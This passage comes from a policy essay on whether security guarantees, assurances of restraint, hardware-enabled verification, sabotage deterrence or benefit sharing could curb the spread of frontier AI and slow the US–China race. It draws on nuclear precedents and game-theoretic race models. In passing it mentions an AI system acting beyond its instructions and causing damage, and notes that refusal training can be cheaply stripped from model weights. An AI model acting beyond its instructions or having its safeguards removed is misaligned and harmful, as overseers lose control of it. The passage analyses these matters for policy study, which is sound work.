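| Conventional response likely | 30% |

Support for British nuclear weapons was slightly higher when an American nuclear response was likely than when it was unlikely. If protection replaced weapons, support should have been lower. Sukin's explanation is that the fighting would probably happen nearer to the ally than to its protector, so a protector that is very willing to use nuclear weapons can be frightening. A stronger arsenal might give Britain more influence over the Americans, or more distance from them.

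The differences are small and only weakly statistically significant. Britain also has nuclear weapons already, so approving of more spending on them is very different from supporting a new programme. The survey gives clearer evidence of the fear itself, with 54% agreeing that the American alliance would bring Britain into a nuclear conflict it could otherwise have avoided. But among the reasons given by supporters of investment who had read about a likely response, only about 4% concerned avoiding American escalation. Most of these supporters wanted to defend Britain or deter its enemies. The experiment is therefore better evidence that strong promises can worry allies than that the worry makes them want weapons.

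People might also trust a protector now but want a bomb because they doubt its future promises. Kim and Jeong (2025), in *Preventive Nuclearization*, analysed a 2023 poll in which about 90% of South Koreans expected the United States to respond militarily to a North Korean nuclear attack. Support for a South Korean bomb was still high, and it was associated with pessimism about the future, including the belief that American power was declining relative to China's. These supporters were worried about the American promise twenty or thirty years from now. A protector can do a lot to make its current promise believable, but it can't bind future governments.

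### How allies see American protection in 2026

That worry has become more immediate. Dalton (2026), in *“Friendly” Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents*, writes that many of America's friends no longer see it as a reliable protector, and lists Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea, Sweden and Ukraine as friendly countries where people are publicly debating nuclear weapons. Payne (2026), in *German Nuclear Independence From Washington?*, notes that the question had seemed closed in Germany since Brandt's government signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

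Dalton expects that allies debating whether to build a bomb will probably decide against it if they consider all the consequences. Some may wait to see who wins the American presidential election in 2028. But a friendlier president might not be enough to reassure them. Peace Research Center Prague's *New cross-national survey data* describes research by Helen Webley-Brown and Sukin which finds that political polarisation in the United States reduces foreigners' trust in the country, whichever party is in power.

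More American weapons probably wouldn't solve this either. Albessard (2026) argues that the important problem is political, because recent American policy has made allies more afraid of being abandoned. During the Cold War, the United States dealt with that fear partly by making it hard for itself to stay out of a war. It stationed thousands of troops on allied soil, so that an invasion would involve Americans from the start, and gave NATO members insight into its nuclear plans through a joint planning group (*Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026).

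### What an AI guarantee could promise

No government is known to have promised to defend another in return for not building frontier AI. The nuclear findings, which show how governments considering nuclear weapons responded to protection, are therefore evidence by analogy. A guarantee would also address only the security motive for building frontier AI.

Existing guarantees also limit what a new one could add. Britain, Canada and most EU members already have a defence treaty with the United States, yet many of them want more AI of their own. Either they don't fully trust the treaty or they have reasons that it doesn't address. The treaty covers armed attack whatever the technology, so it would apply if a neighbour used AI to guide an invasion. To add anything, an AI guarantee would have to offer help with something the treaty leaves uncertain, or go to a country without such a treaty.

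A promise of defence could most obviously cover cyberattacks. Before an attack, the protector could share defensive tools, such as early access to a model that finds weaknesses in software. Anthropic's Project Glasswing has done something like this for organisations in allied countries and for NATO, though without asking any government for restraint. Early access matters most in the months before an attacker can download a model with similar abilities. The protector could also send specialists and lend computing power during an attack, or promise to punish the attacker.

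The more ambitious international AI plans offer little guidance on this. Forethought's Intelsat for AGI includes a promise to respect the sovereignty of outside countries, which concerns the project's own conduct and is different from a promise to defend them against someone else. A workable guarantee would need separate terms for each kind of help, perhaps along these lines:

| Promise | Trigger | Must the protector know who attacked? |
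|---|---|---|
| Early use of defensive tools | The country signs and allows inspections | No |
| Specialists and spare computing power | A request after serious disruption | No |
| Sanctions or a cyber operation against the attacker | Serious damage and an agreed finding of blame | Yes |
| Military force | Deaths or destruction comparable to an armed attack | Yes, with high confidence |

The damage an attack causes should trigger the defence commitment, whether or not the attacker used AI. Investigators may never be able to prove that a model wrote the attacking code, and the harm to a hospital that loses power is the same if a human wrote it. NATO's leaders agreed in 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger their defence clause, but that they would decide case by case. That flexibility suits the protector but leaves the ally unsure what it has been promised, and Narang's results suggest that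 precise commitments are better at discouraging weapons programmes. An enemy might stay just below a precise threshold, so the agreement would also have to count a series of smaller attacks together.

### Finding the attacker in time

Promises to punish an attacker are much harder to keep than promises to help its victim. Governments can take months to blame an attacker publicly, which is too long for an ally whose power grid has failed. After the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine around the world in June 2017, Britain and the United States took until the following February to publicly blame the Russian military. After the satellite company Viasat was attacked at the start of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western governments took about 11 weeks to blame Russia. Governments often know more than they say, and some of the delay comes from coordinating statements with allies.

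AI could make it harder to tell who is responsible for a cyberattack. If many attackers use the same downloadable models, the style of the code will reveal less about who wrote it. An AI system acting beyond its instructions might also cause damage that looks deliberate. The protector and its ally could save time by agreeing in advance on what evidence they need and who judges it. Continuously collecting records from the ally's networks would also save time, because investigators would already have data when an attack occurs.

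Albania's experience suggests that a protector will find it easiest to keep promises of technical help and sanctions against the attacker, which don't require going to war. In July 2022 hackers disabled many of the Albanian government's online services. Albania blamed Iran and broke off diplomatic relations less than eight weeks later. American investigators helped, and a team from US Cyber Command later spent about three months searching Albanian networks for further intrusions. The United States also imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry. Albania, a NATO member, considered invoking the alliance's defence clause but decided not to.

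Help against cyberattacks could build trust in a way that nuclear protection can't. NATO has invoked its defence clause only once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so its members have had to judge the promise mostly without seeing it kept. Cyberattacks are frequent, so a protector that responded well to small ones would give its ally evidence that it keeps its promises, although every attack it ignored would weaken the ally's trust.

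### Making the promise believable

Lanoszka's findings about troops suggest that an ally will want something more tangible than online access. The protector could station cyber specialists permanently in the ally's network centres and run some of its own important systems there, so that an attack on the ally would also harm the protector. The specialists might also notice signs of a secret frontier programme, which would help with verification. The ally would have to let foreigners learn the weaknesses of its networks, which some governments would consider worse than the threat of attack.

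A protector can withdraw defensive tools more easily than an infantry division. It can cut off a model in an afternoon, as the American order of June 2026 showed. This makes Gerzhoy's kind of threat easy to carry out, but it also makes the tools less reassuring to an ally. The ally would be safer with its own equipment and trained staff, which could keep working after a dispute even if it lost access to the newest model.

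Sukin's results point to a different danger, that a protector's attempts to show resolve could endanger its ally. The protector might promise immediate retaliation, perhaps by automated systems operating from the ally's territory, or promise to sabotage a neighbour's AI project before the neighbour gains too large a lead. The neighbour would probably retaliate against the ally first. It would help to require the ally's consent before the protector launches any operation from the ally's networks, and to put most of the effort into defence. The protector also worries that an ally that feels safe will start hacking its neighbour, so the agreement should not cover attacks that the ally provoked.

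### A hostile neighbour and an unreliable protector

A country might face a 10% chance each year that its neighbour will launch an AI-enabled attack, causing losses of 200. A frontier programme of its own would cost 5 a year and remove 60% of whatever risk remained after any outside help. Without a guarantee, the programme would save 12 a year on average, so the government should build it. If a protector promised help that would reduce the chance of attack to 3%, the programme would save only 3.6 a year, less than it costs, and the government would do better to hold back.

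That assumes the government believes the promise. If it thinks there is only a 50% chance that the protector will keep its word, it still faces a 6.5% danger, and a programme that saves 7.8 is worth building. With these invented numbers, the government has to be at least 83% confident before the guarantee changes its decision. Denis Healey, Britain's defence minister in the 1960s, made a similar point about the nuclear umbrella when he said that it took only 5% credibility to deter the Russians, but 95% to reassure the Europeans.

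A second country has no hostile neighbour but fears that the protector itself will one day cut off the chips, cloud services and models its economy depends on. For simplicity, the chance is again 10% a year and the loss 200. Even complete trust in the guarantee does not reduce this risk, because the protector will not defend the country against its own export order. A national programme still saves 12 and costs 5. The guarantee could even strengthen the case for building one, since the country would also lose the defensive tools in a cut-off. If that raised the loss to 230, the programme would save 13.8.

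Most real governments have some of both fears. Poland worries about Russia and also buys American technology, so a guarantee might reduce its interest in frontier AI without ending it. Canada is closer to the second country. Months before the June order, its prime minister, Mark Carney, said in a Davos speech quoted by Dalton that allies would "diversify to hedge against uncertainty". To address that concern, Canada would need a commitment about how the United States will treat it, which a better promise to defend it from Russia or China would not provide.

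## Promises by the leading state not to use AI against others

An assurance of restraint is a state's promise not to attack or coerce others, whereas a security guarantee is a promise to act if someone else attacks. A protector may abandon an ally because fighting would bring heavy losses, while a leading state may break an assurance because it can now attack or coerce others with little loss to itself. A state that pulls further ahead in AI could therefore become better able to defend its allies but less trustworthy when it promises restraint.

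### What the states behind might fear

The worst fear is that one state will get far enough ahead in AI to disarm or dominate all the others. Writers on the subject call this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that the state could get its way in every area of power indefinitely. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how a small lead might grow into such an advantage once a state automates AI research, because each improvement speeds up the next. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects statements of this view, including former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that the military advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents.

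Even with advanced AI, a state may be technically unable to escape nuclear retaliation. Sam Winter-Levy, who co-wrote the Carnegie study of middle powers, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described the obstacles in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. An attacker must destroy all the enemy's weapons at once, disable the networks that carry a launch order, or shoot down the missiles. Destroying all the weapons at once is very hard because submarines hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean that radar can barely penetrate, and their owners can counter better sensors with jamming and decoys. A single surviving submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads.

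Rodriguez, who conducted the interview, notes in a summary that even a first strike that was 95% effective would leave the attacker facing the same stakes. Against 400 warheads, it would leave 20. But a 95% *chance* of destroying them all would be more tempting. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how valuable victory must be to justify a first strike. If the attacker would lose 1,000 units of value from retaliation and nothing from the strike itself, victory must be worth 1,000 when the chance of complete success is 50%, but only about 53 when it is 95%. However, an attacker would struggle to be that confident, because it could not rehearse the strike against the real target.

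Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that disarming strikes are physically possible but have been too expensive, and that AI could cut their cost by the mid-2030s. In one example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so defence costs ten times as much as attack. If AI cut the leading state's cost to $100,000 per interceptor while its rival still paid $1 million per missile, the advantage would shift to the defender. Cheaper engineering might also let the leading state afford thousands of satellites and underwater drones to hunt submarines.

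This depends on the rival's costs staying high. If a rival can download a model only months behind the best one, it can automate much of the same engineering. The leader would also need years to build the satellites and interceptors, and other countries would see many of them go up. The danger is greater if companies keep much stronger models to themselves, or if progress becomes so fast that a lead of a few months matters more than it does now. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND research centre, Mazarr doubts that progress will be so sudden and expects very advanced AI to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, which would give others time to respond.

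Nuclear deterrence protects only the nine countries that have nuclear weapons and whichever allies they are willing to cover. Even with much less than a decisive advantage, the leading state could coerce other countries, for example with a cyberweapon that could shut down their power grids.

### Why a promise of restraint is hard to believe

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so. They want to avoid a preventive war, in which a government attacks now because it expects to be defenseless against the United States in a few years. They argue that reassurance would serve America's own interest, since the country would give up only the ability to crush a rival and would reduce the risk of a terrible war.

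Private companies build most American AI, but Patell and Guest think the government's promises still matter because it can buy what the companies make. Foreigners also may not distinguish between the companies and the government. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

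The promise has the same commitment problem as a deal to share technology, and AI makes it worse in two ways. The first is what Patell and Guest call the *power shift* problem, in which a penalty that looks enormous today could be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. The second is the *type shift* problem, in which a country's leaders or their aims change. Elections and appointments change who is in charge, so an adversary could believe the present government and still expect its successor to attack. The same leaders may also want more once they can easily take it.

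Governments usually try to make promises believable by attaching a cost to them. Patell and Guest compare four ways of doing this.

| Signal | When the leader pays | Possible example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, but only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that stakes its reputation | A dominant state may not need a good reputation |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Paying for research on making AI obey rules | An aggressive state would pay too |
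| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Paying for that research every year | An aggressive state would pay too |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping the promise | Leaving assets with a third party | The assets may be worth less than domination |

The leading state cannot show that its promise is sincere by spending money. Spending often works as a signal because only a sincere government would think it worthwhile, but here an aggressive government would willingly spend at least as much as a restrained one. Both want to avoid being attacked before their AI is ready, and the aggressive one has more to gain from the delay because it plans to dominate everyone afterwards. Only a penalty that depends on what the leader does later can change its behaviour.

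The leader could go further and remove the option of attack, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It might build AI that lacks the most threatening abilities, or that refuses to use them whoever gives the order. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably. Foreign inspectors would have to check the systems they knew about and make sure there were no secret ones. An AI limited to peaceful research might still invent something the armed forces could turn into a weapon, or help build a successor without the restriction. Requiring every future generation of AI to inherit the restriction could address the problem of successors, but it would be dangerous if the restriction turned out to be a mistake.

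### How much reassurance is enough

The appendix to *Demonstrating Restraint* reduces the problem to two conditions, one of which is that the penalty for breaking the promise must be at least as large as the gain. If dominating a rival is worth 500 to an aggressive government, a penalty of 100 will not stop it.

The other condition concerns the rival, which can attack now or wait and risk being dominated. If it would lose 20 units from a preventive war and 200 from being dominated, it should wait as long as it thinks the chance of being dominated is no more than 20/200, or 10%.

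Patell and Guest use this second condition to show how a possible change of intentions can undermine a promise. But in their model, a penalty of 500 or more would restrain even a government that had turned aggressive. The 10% limit therefore matters when the penalty is too small or when nobody knows how much domination would be worth, and both are likely with AI.

The rival's uncertainty makes it easier for the leader to reassure it. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible at all, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 30% chance that the United States would then use it against the rival. The combined chance is 7.5%, which is too low to justify a war. If the rival were certain that the advantage was possible and that the United States would get it first, the United States would have to reduce the 30% to 10%. This is why Patell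 and Guest consider restraint very difficult in the worst case but more feasible in realistic ones. The promise may also need to last only until the rival catches up.

### Would restraint make others want AI less?

Patell and Guest do not claim that restraint by the leading state would persuade other states to give up frontier AI. A state that feels safe from the leader has one less reason to build it, but stopping a government from building takes more reassurance than stopping it from starting a war.

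In the example, suppose the government could instead build its own frontier AI at a cost of 5, which would remove 60% of the danger. This is worth doing whenever the chance of being dominated is above about 4%. A promise that lowered the chance from 15% to 7% would therefore prevent a war but not a national AI programme. The numbers are invented, but an AI programme will nearly always cost less than a war with a great power, so the threshold for starting a programme is probably lower than the threshold for war in reality too.

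This kind of restraint also covers only threats to a state's survival. The American order of June 2026 cut off foreign users' access to two AI models but did not threaten any state's survival, so the United States could have issued it without breaking this promise. To reassure Canada, the United States would also have to promise restraint in its use of export controls.

The states that most fear an American attack are not necessarily the ones whose decisions would affect the spread of AI. China already builds frontier AI, so a believable promise might reduce racing but would not change the number of builders. Most of the middle powers considering national models are American allies that worry mainly about dependence. The promise would probably have the most effect on a country with a capable AI industry, no alliance with the United States, and some reason to fear it.

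A promise of restraint may be more useful as a supplement to other offers. In the earlier example of a government offered an income for staying out of frontier AI, the money was enough until the government feared that the leader might later coerce it. A believable promise not to do so could make the same payment enough again.

### Measures the United States could take now

Patell and Guest propose combining several modest measures, since none would be enough alone. One is to put respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their AI should behave. The United States has already promised to respect sovereignty in the United Nations Charter, so the principle would not be new. However, anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse requests, so the clause would mainly be a public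 statement of intent. A government could make the clause harder to remove quietly by publishing and auditing changes and by limiting who may use an unrestricted version.

Other measures concern who controls the weapons. The president could appoint people with a record of respecting sovereignty, but they might leave or change their minds. The Pentagon can currently place its most sensitive work in "waived" programmes, which it discloses to only a few members and staff of the congressional defence and intelligence committees. Barring weapons that AI helps to design from these programmes would let more people object to their misuse. But a new rule might suggest that such weapons were on the way, which could alarm the governments it was meant to reassure.

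Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, but the wording would need care. A bill introduced in 2014 defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. That definition might not cover an automated attack, which could involve no service members and end within hours. The rules on covert action also let a president delay telling Congress, sometimes indefinitely.

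Most of these measures rely on people in the leading state objecting if it breaks its promise. American voters may not want to punish a president for breaking a promise not to attack an adversary, especially if the attack succeeds. Diplomatic assurances are easy to give, but regular meetings give the other side a chance to notice if American intentions start to change.

### Deposits, locks and automatic penalties

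The more speculative proposals would be much more burdensome for the United States. It could place assets with a third party, which would keep them if the United States broke its promise. Money is a poor choice because the United States could wait until it got the money back and then attack. Patell and Guest instead suggest that the United States keep many AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked someone. The chips would have to be worth more than the gains from an attack. An aggressive United States might also try to take them back by force, though it would then have to strike the host and the victim at the same time.

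This would also give the host some of the leverage that middle powers want. A country with cheap electricity could ask for such chips instead of a promise about access, provided the United States depended on them.

"Active shields" are weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. They would have to make up most of the arsenal, since the United States could otherwise attack with its other weapons. The owner might also fake an attack to make them fire, or an enemy might hide a real attack to prevent them from firing. A simpler restriction would disable a missile if it entered a particular country's airspace, which would only require detecting the missile's location.

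Finally, important American systems could be designed to shut down automatically if the United States struck first. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar automatic penalty, under which United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany triggered it in 2025, and the sanctions returned. But that penalty fell on Iran, which was much weaker than the states enforcing it. No superpower has accepted a comparable penalty, and a false alarm could leave the United States defenceless. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would agree to such measures today.

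### What a chip would have to prove

Some of these promises would be easier to check if the AI hardware enforced them. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose attaching a tamper-resistant processor to each advanced AI chip. The processor could prove to outsiders that the chip had followed certain rules, or block computations that broke them. The rules might cap the size of a training run or, much more speculatively, restrict a military drone to defensive use. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop.

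A suspicious state would first want to know that the processor's design had no hidden weakness. It would have reason to worry, since people have long suspected that America's National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards. Rival blocs could design the processor together and justify every choice. Alternatively, each bloc could supply its own processor, and the chip would lock if their outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie hope this duplication would add little to the chip's cost.

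The state would also need to know that factories had followed the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest stationing observers from each bloc in the factories and testing one in every thousand finished devices, chosen at random. If somebody had tampered with 1,000 devices, there would be a 63% chance of testing at least one of them. With 100, the chance would be under 10%. Sampling could therefore expose preparations for a large secret training run, but it would protect poorly against theft, because a single compromised device might be enough to extract a model.

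Even perfect devices would provide no evidence about chips that lacked them. Inspectors would have to track chip production and rely on intelligence agencies to look for hidden stocks, which is difficult because perhaps a million AI chips are already unaccounted for.

Followers might not be satisfied with a promise of restraint even if they could verify it. Aarne and Petrie distinguish a *sovereignty guarantee*, under which the leader keeps advancing but promises not to threaten others, from a *balance of power guarantee*, which stops the leader from getting too far ahead. Leaders would much prefer the first. Followers may prefer the second, because under the first they would be too weak to demand a new agreement if the leader later invented a weapon that the original didn't cover.

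Sharing the leading models is one way to preserve the balance. With the proposed hardware, a leader could send a model to another country's chips, where that country could use it privately and permanently but could not copy it. This would ease much of the fear of losing access without handing over usable weights. However, the hardware would have to withstand attacks by a government that had physical possession of the chips and years to work on them.

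### What Ukraine and Libya were promised

The third premise of the demand-side case is that a state can trust the promise it receives. On 5 December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain signed a memorandum with Ukraine in Budapest as it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to respect Ukraine's independence and borders and not to use force or economic coercion against it. They also promised to consult if questions arose about these commitments, and to seek help from the UN Security Council if someone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, but they did not promise to fight for it.

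Ukraine sent its last nuclear warheads to Russia in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. When Ukraine asked for consultations in March 2014, Russia's foreign minister declined to take part. President Putin suggested that Ukraine's revolution had created a new state, with which Russia had no such agreement. Ukraine registered the document with the United Nations only in October 2014, after it had lost Crimea, according to the treaty record in the National Security Archive's *Memorandum on Security Assurances* (1994).

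The promise that failed in the Budapest Memorandum was Russia's assurance of restraint, although people often describe the memorandum as a failed defence guarantee. The assurance had the weaknesses that Patell and Guest describe. The memorandum specified no penalty, and Vladimir Putin broke the promise 20 years after an earlier president, Boris Yeltsin, had signed it. Western countries imposed sanctions, but Putin could not have known in advance exactly how severe they would be, and they did not make Russia withdraw.

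Ukraine might not have been safe even if it had kept the nuclear weapons. Russia controlled the launch codes, so Ukraine would have had to establish its own control under pressure from both Moscow and Washington. Belarus and Kazakhstan received the same assurances and Russia has invaded neither, but Ukraine's case is famous partly because the promise to it failed.

Libya's bargain was less formal. In December 2003, after secret talks with the United States and Britain, Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up Libya's nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The main rewards were an end to sanctions and normal diplomatic relations. Other governments soon held Libya up as a model. 38 North's *Libyan Lessons for North Korea* (2011) cites a newspaper report that South Korea had sent its foreign minister to ask Gaddafi to persuade Kim Jong Il to disarm as well.

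In March 2011 the United States and its European allies began bombing Gaddafi's forces during an uprising, with UN authorisation to protect civilians. Rebels killed Gaddafi that October. A North Korean official called Libya's earlier nuclear disarmament deal "an invasion tactic to disarm the country" (news report quoted by National Review, 2011). An American spokesman replied that the bombing had "absolutely no connection" with Libya's decision to disarm (Hwang, 2011, *U.S. dismisses N. Korea's claim Libya's nuke abandonment led to bombings*).

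The spokesman may have been right about why the United States attacked. But bombing a nuclear-armed Libya would have been much more dangerous, and that is what matters to a government considering disarmament. Libya was still far from having a bomb in 2003, so it might not have had one by 2011 even if it had kept its programme. The bombing also didn't cause North Korea's programme. As the Council on Foreign Relations notes, North Korea had already rejected the "Libya model" and tested a nuclear device in 2006, but the bombing gave it a better argument for keeping its weapons.

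Libya also shows a gap in promises to respect sovereignty. The allies said they were protecting Libyans from their own government, and a future state leading in AI would probably want to keep the right to do the same. An autocrat would fear that exception more than almost anything else in the agreement. American law was a weak restraint too. The Obama administration argued that the air campaign did not count as "hostilities", so the usual 60-day limit on fighting without congressional approval did not apply.

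A government offered an AI assurance could reasonably conclude from these cases that it should keep some ability to resume its programme, and ask for a penalty for breaking the promise that takes effect without a new political decision. Its risk would be less familiar than Ukraine's, because Ukraine had a good idea in 1994 of what Russia's army could do, while nobody can say what a leader in AI will be able to do in ten years.

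### Sabotage or resilience

Hendrycks and colleagues propose an arrangement that requires much less trust. Under what they call mutual assured AI malfunction, a state that bids for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Rivals could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, openly attack the data centre's cooling or power systems and, as a last resort, use missiles. Sabotage is meant to stop any state from gaining overwhelming power, so rivals would not have to rely on a leader's promise about how it will use that power.

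Some proponents of deterrence think the threat of attack on AI projects already exists, because large data centres are hard to defend. They want states to keep this threat stable by making clear what would provoke an attack, building data centres away from cities, and allowing enough inspection for rivals to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary online service. They also want states to agree not to armour data centres, because a state that could protect its project might try to dominate the others.

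Mazarr doubts the threat would work. Without nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland. There is no obvious point at which progress becomes dangerous enough to justify an attack, and intelligence about that progress would be unreliable. Each side would therefore watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia", ready to start a war over a mistake. This objection is strong against missile strikes but weaker against covert sabotage, which a state could use more selectively and with less risk of war.

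Two RAND proposals rely on resilience instead. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to strengthen its AI industry against attack and develop ways to counter its adversaries' AI-enabled weapons. They aim to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Mazarr would add formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects, better intelligence, and continued investment so that neither falls far behind. The promise not to attack would apply before anyone has a decisive advantage, so it would complement the one Patell and Guest discuss.

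The two approaches conflict over data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want them to remain vulnerable, while Mazarr wants to disperse, hide and harden them. A follower that relied on sabotage could see a leader's new defences as preparation for a bid for dominance, even if the leader only wanted to feel safe.

Sabotage and resilience would also affect other countries' demand for AI differently. The threat of sabotage could discourage a government from starting a frontier programme by making the programme likely to fail, but the government would want one just as much. A country unable to sabotage the leader would still be exposed to it. Resilience would reduce demand by limiting the harm the leader could do. In the earlier example, suppose better backups and defences cut the loss a country would suffer under domination from 200 to 80. A frontier programme would then be worth building only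 if the government put the chance of domination above about 10%, instead of 4%. Even a middle power that distrusted the leader could build resilience, although some of the best defensive tools would probably be the leader's own models.

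## Whether these measures can slow a race between the United States and China

The United States and China already build frontier AI, so no offer can stop them from starting. An offer might still slow their race if it made them less afraid of losing. A measure can limit the spread of frontier AI without slowing the race, and vice versa.

During the Cold War, the number of nuclear states stayed low while the superpowers kept building weapons. Something similar could happen in AI if Canada, India and the European Union accepted guaranteed access to American models and gave up frontier training. American companies would face the same Chinese rivals as before and would have more customers to pay for the next model.

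A measure can limit spread while making the race worse. In the early 1960s, the United States proposed a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and multinational crews, partly so that West Germany would not want its own bomb. The Soviet Union thought this would bring West Germans too close to nuclear weapons, and the dispute held up the Non-Proliferation Treaty until the United States dropped the idea. Forethought's proposed Intelsat for AGI carries a similar risk, since its nine founders would be the United States and eight friendly countries. Part-ownership might satisfy Germany or Japan, but China would then face a rival with more money, engineers and chip equipment.

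Slowing the race could also increase the spread of frontier AI. A national programme is more likely to reach the frontier if the frontier moves slowly, so a successful deal between the United States and China might encourage other countries to try.

### Trading safety for speed

Bova and colleagues based their analysis of profit pledges on an early theory of AI races from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In that model, the team with the highest *capability* minus *safety* wins, and its safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster. *Enmity* is how much a team minds a rival winning. If disaster is avoided, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and every other team gets 1 minus its enmity. Otherwise, every team gets 0.

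Suppose the United States has a capability of 0.9, China has 0.5, enmity is 0.8, and both countries know these values. If the United States chose a safety of 0.6, its score would be 0.3, and China could win with a safety just under 0.2. Winning would be worth about 0.2 to China, while losing would be worth 0.12 (0.2 × 0.6). China would therefore cut its precautions and overtake the United States.

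The United States can foresee this, so it lowers its own safety to 0.5. That level follows from the earlier formula, the leader's advantage divided by enmity. China would now need a safety below 0.1 to win, and winning at that risk is worth no more to it than losing. The United States therefore stays ahead, with a 50% chance of disaster. If its advantage were only 0.1, the chance of disaster would be 87.5%.

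Only the gap between the first two teams matters in this example. A third country with a capability of 0.2 could not win even if it took no precautions, so persuading it to stay out would not reduce the risk of disaster. Persuading a potential runner-up to stay out would help much more. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the risk rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five, because the leader is more likely to have a close rival.

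The example also shows why a wider coalition might not help. If new allies raised the American advantage to 0.5 but alarmed China enough to raise enmity to 1, the chance of disaster would still be 50%.

### Sharing the prize

Benefit sharing would work by lowering enmity. Suppose each side promises to share benefits worth a fifth of the prize with the other if it wins. The winner then keeps 0.8, and the loser gets 0.4 instead of 0.2. Losing is now half as good as winning, so enmity is effectively 0.5. The United States can raise its safety to 0.8 without tempting China to overtake, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 20%.

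Both sides gain from this. China's expected payoff rises from 0.1 to 0.32, and the American payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.64, even though the United States gives away a fifth of the prize. If only the United States makes the promise, the chance of disaster falls to 33%, and the American payoff still rises to 0.53.

The promise has a similar effect in a game Gan uses to study a pause between two countries. Each country chooses whether to pause or keep advancing, and its payoff depends on the other's choice.

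| Choice | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Advance | 3.2 | 1.0 |

The race between the United States and China is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer a mutual pause to a race. In Gan's example, a country that wins alone gains an advantage worth 4 from being in control. If it had to share a quarter of that advantage, advancing alone would be worth only 2.4, and pausing while the rival advanced would be worth 1.4. Each country would then do better to pause, whatever the other did.

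These payoffs are invented, and the calculation assumes that countries can divide strategic control like money. If the Chinese government expected an American victory to end its rule, it would also need a believable assurance that the United States would show restraint, which would lower enmity more directly.

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute that the race is really a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that advocates of racing overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes the other side more likely to race. If governments came to believe this, they might slow down without an offer from anyone.

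### Whether rivals should know where they stand

Knowing more about a rival can make a race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams whose capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1:

| What each team knows | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 50% | 0% |
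| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

A team that knows neither side's capability can't tell whether a small cut in precautions would change the result, so it has less reason to risk one. When both teams know both capabilities, the runner-up can see when the race is close enough to make cutting precautions worth the risk, and the leader has to cut its own to stay ahead. At a lower enmity of 0.5, however, publishing both capabilities is safer than letting each team know only its own.

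This result seems to count against advice such as that in *The Closing Window* (2026), which recommends that the United States and China tell each other where their major data centres are and how capable their internal models have become. But the teams in the early model choose their precautions once and can't respond to each other. A real rival can slow down when the other does, and speed up if the other cheats.

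*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once AI gets ahead of safety research. Racing is the only stable outcome if the danger is low, and a paced approach is the only one if it is high. At levels in between, either can be stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

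Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 10% a year if they raced and by 5% if they kept pace with safety research. Both would prefer the slower pace if racing added more than a 5% annual chance of disaster. They might still race, because each could gain by getting ahead of the other.

In this model, secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) similarly relies on each firm seeing immediately when the other has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh write about firms, but think the results of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* might also apply to the United States and China.

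Better information can also make a bargain easier to reach. Bova and colleagues find that firms are often more willing to pledge part of their profits once they know one another's capabilities, because they can see how dangerous the race is. The early result is therefore a reason to combine disclosure with an agreement, but it gives governments that are trying to verify a deal little reason to keep secrets from each other.

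### Slowing alone and slowing together

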